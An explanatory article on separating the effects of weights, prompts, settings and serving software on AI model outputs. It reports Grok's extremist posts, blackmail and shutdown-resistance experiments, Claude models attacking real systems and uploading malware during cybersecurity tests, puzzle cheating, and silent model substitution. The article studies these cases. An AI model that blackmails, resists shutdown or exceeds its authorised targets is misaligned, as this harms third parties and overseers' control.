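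According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 limits its work to what the user asked for at low and medium effort, and low effort risks shallow reasoning on moderately complex tasks. At high effort and above, it uses tools substantially more in coding and search. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that at higher effort levels, Fable 5.2 sometimes started subagents (additional model instances that work on part of a task) to review its own work. Fable 5.1 did not do this on the same tasks. Someone who saw only the log might call this a disposition of Fable 5.2 without realising that it depended on the effort level.

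Effort levels with the same name are not equivalent across models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. But Opus 5.5's default is one level lower, so a developer who upgrades without specifying an effort changes both the weights and the setting. Moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 raises the default. Requests still succeed, and the only signs of the change are differences in cost, speed and results. Companies can also change the defaults in their products, as Anthropic did in its coding tool, Claude Code.

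With thinking turned off, Opus 5 occasionally writes its instructions to a tool as ordinary text or shows internal formatting tags in its answer. This is more likely a documented side effect of the setting than a leak of something the model was hiding, though a screenshot could suggest otherwise. Users can't turn thinking off on Opus 5.5, so this setting can't explain similar text from that model.

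Developers can still change the system prompt, and both Anthropic and Google direct them to it now that the sampling settings are gone. It can change the content of a reply much more specifically than temperature can. On Claude Opus 5, developers can also add system messages mid-conversation, directly after a user's turn, and a screenshot of the chat might not show them. But prompts don't fully replace the other controls. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

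## What system prompts account for

A system prompt changes what a model writes without changing its weights, so adding a line and later deleting it leaves the model as it was. But the line can change the output more than a temperature setting can, because it can make a sentence that had almost no chance of appearing the most likely one.

The hidden text can come from the company's product, the developer, the user's saved preferences or tools. When a model searches the web, opens a file or reads a social media thread, the results are added to the same context. Text from a tool isn't strictly a system prompt, but it can steer a reply in the same way, and a screenshot is just as likely to leave it out.

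### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

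xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the Grok bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the added text or name the person responsible. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but a chatbot can invent such details.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reported. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever edited the prompt had got round the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. And the May explanation left a gap. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the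 same change lay behind a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll.

The July incident had a less direct cause, an update to code upstream of the model that xAI made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the update brought back "a set of deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, and that xAI froze the bot's account, although people could still use Grok privately.

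xAI blamed instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it found these instructions through ablations (removing one component at a time to measure its effect), but it published no rates. It also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model.

### Whether the instructions clear Grok's weights

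xAI's defence is sound in a narrow sense. By its account, nobody had retrained the model, and the fix was to delete some old instructions. But "independent of the model" could also mean that any model would have written those posts, which is a much stronger claim. To test it, someone would have to give several other models the same instructions and the same posts from X, sample each many times, and compare how often they wrote similar posts. xAI's statement included no such comparison.

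Blaming the system prompt is a fairly convincing defence for the May incident. If a prompt orders a particular answer on a political topic, giving that answer is mainly evidence that the model follows instructions. Another model might have refused, or kept the topic out of its answers to baseball questions, so the weights may have contributed even here.

The instructions that xAI blamed in July mentioned neither Hitler nor Jews, and "match the tone of this post" does not by itself explain praise of Hitler. Part of the explanation is the extremist posts that Grok was reading, which xAI acknowledged. The rest has to come from what the model had learned to do with such posts. Musk said at the time that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. This describes a tendency in the model, at least under that prompt, and fits poorly with the claim that the model had nothing to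 do with the behaviour.

### Removing lines from a blackmail scenario

Researchers can separate the system prompt's effect from the model's better than xAI's readers could, because they can test one model with and without a line of the prompt, then test other models on the same prompt. The best-known experiments of this kind are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), by Lynch and colleagues. In one scenario, a model working at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair.

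Lynch and colleagues then removed the instruction that gave the model a goal, and told it that its replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so the stated goal was not necessary for this behaviour, although the threat of replacement remained.

A less conspicuous line in a prompt had a large effect in an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, cited in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases. Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, and the line told it to analyse its situation and what this implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The model blackmailed someone in 86 per cent of runs with the line and 18 per cent without it. The line never mentions blackmail, so a reader of the prompt could easily overlook it. Even the rate without the line is high, given that nobody asked the model to blackmail anyone.

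Such comparisons can overstate the effect of the change being tested. If researchers tune a scenario until a model misbehaves and then change one thing, the rate of misbehaviour will tend to fall whatever they change, because they started from an unusually effective version. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, typically saw no misconduct in the first versions of their tests, and had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. Lynch and colleagues list similar adjustments. Such tuning could explain some of the drop from 86 to 18 per cent. Deleting an irrelevant line of similar length instead would show how much.

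Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reduced the problem by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They then varied 12 features independently in 11 test environments and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. In a typical environment, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company stop using it. They modelled the odds of misconduct as

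odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b is a baseline for a particular model in a particular environment and each c is the effect of one feature. Each feature therefore multiplies the odds.

If a line in the prompt multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by ten, a model that misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of runs without the line will do so in about 1 per cent with it, while one that starts at 20 per cent will rise to 71 per cent. Only the second model becomes dangerous, although the line changes the odds equally in both. In Hopman and colleagues' experiment, deleting a line from the prompt divided the odds of blackmail by about 28.

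The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's goals, discouraging actions that humans would disapprove of, and telling the model to act independently or to consult people. Three of these are plain instructions. Half of the 12 features, such as a threat to replace the model, were "strategic", meaning they changed whether misconduct would serve the model's goals. The other half included instructions about how to reason, filler text and the date. The two halves explained behaviour about equally well. If models misbehaved only when it served a goal, the strategic half should have explained behaviour much better.

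The published blackmail scenario may no longer be a useful test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran it and a corporate-espionage scenario using the published prompt template and tools. None of the 48 runs produced the harmful action, with either ordinary step-by-step reasoning or a prompt meant to improve ethical reasoning. The paper attributes this to defence in depth against scenarios whose structure is public, and recommends using harder, less public scenarios.

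The 48 runs cover 16 combinations of model, scenario and reasoning prompt, with only three runs each. A model that blackmailed 30 per cent of the time would still have a 34 per cent chance of not doing so in any of three runs, and some of the runs testing for blackmail ended before the model had finished deliberating. Still, very similar prompts produced blackmail from many models in 2025 and none here. The newer models may have learned to behave better, or they may just have learned to recognise a well-known test.

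### Shutdown and ambiguous instructions

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, suspected instead that the models had received conflicting instructions.

They built a close copy of the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time with a command and submit all its answers at the end. After the third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. Obeying meant running the command anyway and losing the chance to submit. Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

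| Instructions | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No mention of shutdown, which comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

Any action other than running the command counted as a failure, including an attempt to submit early or save the answers, so the 7 per cent doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of episodes. The priority instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Under the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 samples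 each.

Gemini's written reasoning also supported this. It included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the failures without a warning and 89 per cent of the smaller number with one.

The wording of the clarification matters, though. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions did not eliminate the resistance, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that those versions worked less well than theirs. Palisade later published more than 100,000 trials on 13 models as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The models differed substantially under the same conditions. They were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, the opposite of what a developer would expect.

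Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against a strong survival drive in this setting, since the threat of being wiped and replaced made no difference. It is weaker evidence that the models had no relevant tendency. With the original wording, something in the weights inclined the models to finish the task rather than accept the shutdown, and a clear instruction outweighed that tendency.

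People disagree about how reassuring that is. Some argue that a tendency to put finishing a task above everything else is manageable if developers can state a limit in plain language and rely on models to respect it. Others argue that avoiding shutdown is only one of many unwanted actions that help a model complete a task, and nobody can write an instruction against each of them in advance.

Some behaviour is also harder to change with instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that the cheating was very difficult to stop by prompting. Most of it disappeared when the model played against a human. An investigator who had tried only new instructions would have concluded that the cheating hardly depended on context.

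### Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic explained at the time that when Claude's search led it to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

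That explanation attributes the conduct mainly to a false statement in the prompt. Anthropic revised the explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The assessment covers four incidents, including one found later. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued the task recklessly.

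In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic tested this apparent belief by showing each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise a real system but rarely did so during the task.

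Researchers then returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, strengthened the evidence that the internet was real and sampled new continuations. The share in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at around 45 per cent. If the false statement in the prompt had been the main cause, casting this much doubt on it should have changed the model's actions.

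Mythos 5 behaved differently when one added line stated that the host was live on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Another fault was that none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems immediately before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time. With three of the model's own turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. A correct instruction at the start might therefore have had little effect by the end of a run lasting hundreds of turns.

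Claude Opus 4.7 didn't make the same mistake about reality. It recognised that its target was a real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and attacked it anyway. Editing the transcript showed what its behaviour depended on:

| Change to the transcript | Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
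| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Edits that supplied evidence about permission made a large difference, but edits that supplied evidence that the company was real made none. Without such edits, Opus 4.7 almost never brought up permission unprompted. When Anthropic's researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether this covered a real company's systems, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

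In the other two incidents, the models had no easy way to quit. An internal research model began attacking other machines after its target went offline. When researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail.

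### Explaining an action without clearing the model

Anthropic's experiments suggest that better instructions would have prevented much of this behaviour. The company's verdict is still reasonable, because the prompt and the weights can both make a difference. Researchers can test the prompt's effect on this model by removing or correcting a line, and they can test the weights' effect under this prompt by giving the same text to other models.

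The further an action goes beyond the instructions, the more of it comes from the model. Mythos 5's instructions were to capture a flag from a fictional company. They didn't include publishing malware where strangers could install it or using a stranger's credentials.

For the second comparison, Anthropic had nine models continue from the same decision points for one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had originally committed to the upload, it declined to proceed about 23 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.1 declined about 85 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined. The ranking didn't hold on the internal research model's transcript, where Opus 5 almost never declined. Continuing another model's work for one turn is also an artificial test.

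When Anthropic simulated similar exercises from the start, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The models were right when they wrote that their surroundings were fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others is more informative than any single rate.

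Changing the training while keeping the scenario the same gives the clearest evidence about the weights. In a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

Training probably also explains part of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and finished training it with more of these exercises. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, but it did not find a single root cause.

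Whether "misaligned" is the right word depends on what the model knew. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on diagnosing such cases, argues that a harmful action alone does not establish misalignment, because confusion can produce the same action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm.

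Mythos 5 doesn't fit either description neatly. It wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. A definition based on knowledge would excuse a model that reliably reasons itself out of what it knows. Anthropic found some signs of unspoken doubt using tools that read the model's internal state, but treats them as weak evidence.

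The misconfiguration may not have been essential either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that test, the model had internet access by design.

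## Serving faults, substituted models and randomness at temperature zero

The software that runs a model can ruin its output even when the weights, prompt and sampling settings are as intended. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish. One user complained that every conversation with GPT-4 quickly turned into garbage. Some replies mixed Spanish and English, and a long answer to a coding question included the phrase "let's keep the line as if AI in the room".

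Before OpenAI confirmed a cause, Reddit users suspected a change in temperature, as Bathgate reported in *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. The guess was reasonable because the replies looked like text sampled at a high temperature, and people using the ChatGPT website could neither see nor change that setting.

The guess was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step that chooses tokens. Kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. A fault of this kind can corrupt a reply as follows:

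1. The server holds a correct copy of the weights in memory.
2. A faulty kernel makes errors when it multiplies and adds those numbers, so some tokens get the wrong scores.
3. Softmax turns the wrong scores into wrong probabilities, and the sampling rule draws a token from them as usual.
4. The bad token joins the text, and the model continues from it using the same faulty kernel.

OpenAI did not specify which kernels failed, so the error may have come later than step 2, for example in the draw. Either way, OpenAI fixed the software and did not retrain GPT-4. Its status page listed ChatGPT as working normally less than eight hours after the investigation began, and retraining would have taken far longer.

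A fault can change the ranking of tokens, which temperature never does. If a faulty kernel adds 4 to the last score in the toy vocabulary with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 0.6 to 24 per cent, and it overtakes two higher-scoring tokens. But if the fault instead halved every score, the probabilities would be exactly those of temperature 2, and nobody could distinguish the two causes from the text alone.

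### Three changes to Claude Code

Gibberish at least makes it obvious that something has broken. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a vaguer complaint, which was that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
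| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

None of these changes altered the weights, and Anthropic's API was unaffected.

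Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude was only slightly less capable at medium effort and much faster. Anthropic added notices telling people they could raise the setting, but most stayed on medium.

The bug came from an attempt to save money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Someone reading the log might have called the model careless, when the software had removed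 text the model needed.

The length instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing found no problem. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time while running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction lasted four days and came last, so it can't explain the complaints that Anthropic began investigating in early March.

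The changes looked like one general decline because they reached different people at different times. A user who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone on the default setting who returned to an open session after a long break on 30 March was affected by two of them at once. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was in effect. Each complaint could be accurate even if another user failed to reproduce it.

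Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems for several reasons. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that ran a fresh session from start to finish would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One was a server experiment limited to Anthropic's staff. The other changed how the tool displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

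This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check most of it. But the company is specific about dates and models, and admits mistakes that customers could not have identified themselves.

### Which model answered

An investigator also needs to know which model wrote a reply, and the product's name may not identify it. In the ChatGPT Voice clip from September 2026, for example, an older model called itself GPT-6 and miscounted the e's in "seventeen". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the product's voice model listens and speaks continuously, and passes questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model in the background. At launch in July, the background model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI planned to replace it as newer models came out.

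One voice can therefore deliver answers from two models. The pair depends on the date and the user's subscription, since paying users get GPT-Live-1 by default and free users get a smaller version. If GPT-6 had become the background model by September, the claim in the clip was partly right about the product but wrong about the model that was speaking. In the API version, released three days before the clip, GPT-Live-1 can delegate to the models and tools paired with it, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, so another company's voice app could use the same voice with a different background model.

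The man who made the clip asked why the system had not consulted a stronger model after he objected to the answer. Landymore reports that the OpenAI employee called this a good point. GPT-Live-1 produced the wrong count, but the failure to consult a stronger model was a fault of the whole system.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared features such as the accuracy and structure of the models' reasoning. They did not ask models to identify themselves, because a system prompt can supply a model's name.

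Some products change models during a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes automatic checks on every request to its Fable models. If a check blocks a request about offensive hacking, the app reruns the request on Opus 4.8. It uses Opus 5 for blocked requests about biology, chemistry or the development of frontier language models. The app shows the user a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. It then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

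A screenshot can easily leave out both the notice and the label. Many of the blocked subjects also produce alarming screenshots, so a frightening reply about malware that someone attributes to Fable is more likely than usual to have come from Opus. The user may not have raised the subject, because the checks also cover files, saved memories and search results. On the API, automatic switching is off unless a developer configures it.

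In these apps, the company discloses the switch, but some resellers don't. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface, and found silent substitutions. Some gateways also lost information from earlier in a conversation, which to the user looks much like a forgetful model, as the Claude Code bug did.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini where the official service is unavailable. These services do not document where their answers come from. The study found 17 of them, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in depth. Of 24 endpoints (a particular model at a particular service), 11 failed a test that compares replies with the "fingerprints" of known models, and three more differed substantially from the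 official versions. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through all three resellers.

Some shadow endpoints had lower harmfulness scores than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high. A researcher who used one of these services could publish a finding about "Gemini" that came from different weights. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match is probabilistic and doesn't prove which model answered or what the operator intended. Their figures cover only the three services they tested.

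Substitution is harder to detect when a service swaps the model for only some replies. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the outliers. In one simulation, Qwen3.6-27B wrote a tenth of the replies in place of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Given 200 short replies, the test detected the swap 33 per cent of the time. A substitute from a different model family was much easier to catch, but no test of this kind can establish much from a single screenshot.

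### Different hosts, same weights

Honest companies can also get different behaviour from the same open weights. *API-TAIL* covers 37 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter. Of the 36 that Mei and colleagues could classify, eight used weights rounded to 4 bits, six ignored the temperature in the request, and two added a system prompt of their own. Some did more than one of these.

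One of the two endpoints with an added system prompt behaved so differently that the substitution test flagged it in 79 per cent of trials with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. Nothing suggests that it was running the wrong model, but someone comparing its output with another host's might conclude that the weights were different.

Even the developer's own service may not show how the weights behave by themselves. In earlier work, Mei and colleagues found that the endpoint run by Qwen's developer applied a presence penalty, which discourages repetition by subtracting a fixed amount, here about 1.5, from the score of any token already used. At temperature 1, this divides the token's odds relative to an unused token by about 4.5. A loop that appears on a host without the penalty might never appear on the developer's service.

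Numerical precision may also leave traces in a model's replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a classifier could use only the text of replies to tell apart pairs of hosts that served the same model at different stated precisions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier scored 1.00 for one Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. The hosts may have differed in other ways, so precision may not explain all of the difference.

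*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates the effect of the inference engine, the program that runs the weights. It uses five open models to compare five popular engines, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, with a reference version from Hugging Face. Mei and colleagues cite it as evidence that the engine can change a model's output even when the weights and decoding settings stay fixed.

Differences between hosts are common. In 2025, Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama endpoints they audited deviated from the reference weights, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes.

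### Why the same prompt can get different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different replies at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. This is why some of Larsen's prompts switched between refusal and compliance. The replies vary because rounding in the model's calculations can change with the other requests the server is processing at the same time.

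Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 3, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1,233, which rounds to 1,230. Each 4 is rounded away in the same way, so the total is still 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1,230 and the second gives 8. Their sum is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

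The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is, because servers save time by processing many users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processors. With only one request, the kernel splits that request's sum between the processors so that neither is idle, which means adding in pairs. With four requests, each processor has enough to do, so it adds all the numbers for one request from left to right before moving on to the next. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,240 on a quiet server and 1,230 on a busy one.

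*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that outputs vary at temperature zero mainly because servers process each request in a batch with others, and the batch changes. A common explanation is instead that a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and a typical model's calculations are also repeatable if the whole batch is the same. Users can't see or control who else is sending requests, so the variation looks random to them. Servers that use other kinds of chip have the same problem.

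Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and each expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the experts a token reaches can therefore depend on which other requests are in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the overall effect by giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". More differences followed later.

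Most of these differences are presumably as harmless as the first one, and the experiment used only one prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change greedy replies. The effect can be larger in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can change the line of reasoning and the final answer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which task scores differed by up to 70 per cent between the best and worst of several supposedly identical runs.

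Rounding differences are far less disruptive than the ChatGPT fault, because they can change a greedy choice only when the top tokens have almost equal scores. If the server was working properly and using temperature zero, every token in a hostile reply therefore had the highest score, or very close to it, given the text so far. Such a reply is much stronger evidence about the weights and the context than one sampled at temperature 1. It may still be hard to reproduce, because rounding can change which token is chosen at an early near-tie and lead to a different continuation.

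### The cost of repeatable output

Engineers can remove this variation by writing kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The kernels are slower because they can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62 per cent longer than the standard. SGLang's developers reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

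The slowdown can be much greater on a large, busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced a server's token output by up to 74 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output also forces the whole batch to use the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56 per cent in its example. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification, and not for serving the public.

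Newer methods are emerging that slow the server less than batch-invariant kernels do. *CoRun* processes each new prompt by itself, then pads every later batch to one fixed size with dummy entries. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change, so the server can keep using these faster kernels. In a test with 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

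As of late 2026, two of the most popular programs for serving open models offer a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta feature and lists the models its developers have tested, including versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. In both programs, the mode is off unless the person who starts the server turns it on, so people using another company's server can't turn it on themselves.

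These modes have limits. CoRun's guarantee, for example, holds only if the hardware, software, weights, numerical precision and division of work among GPUs stay the same. Someone who reruns a prompt on a different type of GPU may still get a different reply.

A server can exactly reproduce a reply sampled at a temperature above zero, such as 0.8, if it uses a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels. The seed makes the random draws repeatable, and the kernels keep the scores the same. Hydari and Iqbal stress that these are separate controls. Using both would help an investigator who wanted to recreate a strange output.

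The same feature can mislead someone trying to measure how often a behaviour occurs. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. A tester who sent one prompt 1,000 times without changing the seed would get the same reply each time, and might conclude that the model always answers that way.

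## Testing whether a behaviour belongs to the weights

To find out whether a strange reply came from the weights, the prompt, the settings or the serving stack, an investigator has to run the model again under controlled conditions. The tests work best in this order:

1. Confirm that the transcript is genuine and complete, and find out which model wrote it.
2. Send the exact request many times and count how often the behaviour returns.
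3. Change one factor at a time, such as the system prompt or the temperature.
4. Change several factors together, in every combination.
5. Give the same request to other models.
6. Restart the reply from different points to find where it turned.
7. Calculate how likely the output was, if token probabilities are available.

A developer can check a transcript against its own logs. Outsiders need a saved API response or a shared link, since anyone can edit a screenshot. Even a correct model name may refer to more than one system. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, found that a provider ran one model on two backends with different fingerprints. Each backend was close to deterministic at temperature zero, but pooling replies from both would have added variation.

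### Repeating the exact request

The repeated request has to match the original word for word, because small changes in wording can greatly change how often the behaviour appears. Someone who retypes the gist of a viral prompt and gets a polite answer has not tested the original prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat safety training. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The most effective rewording raised that chance to 19 per cent.

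If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean tries:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred tries without a recurrence rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1 in 10,000 behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 30,000 tries, each with a fresh random seed.

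That many tries is affordable if the prompt is short. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so 30,000 replies of 500 tokens each, including any reasoning, would cost about $300. If each request also included a 20,000-token conversation, the input would cost another $2,400, or less if stored computations were reused.

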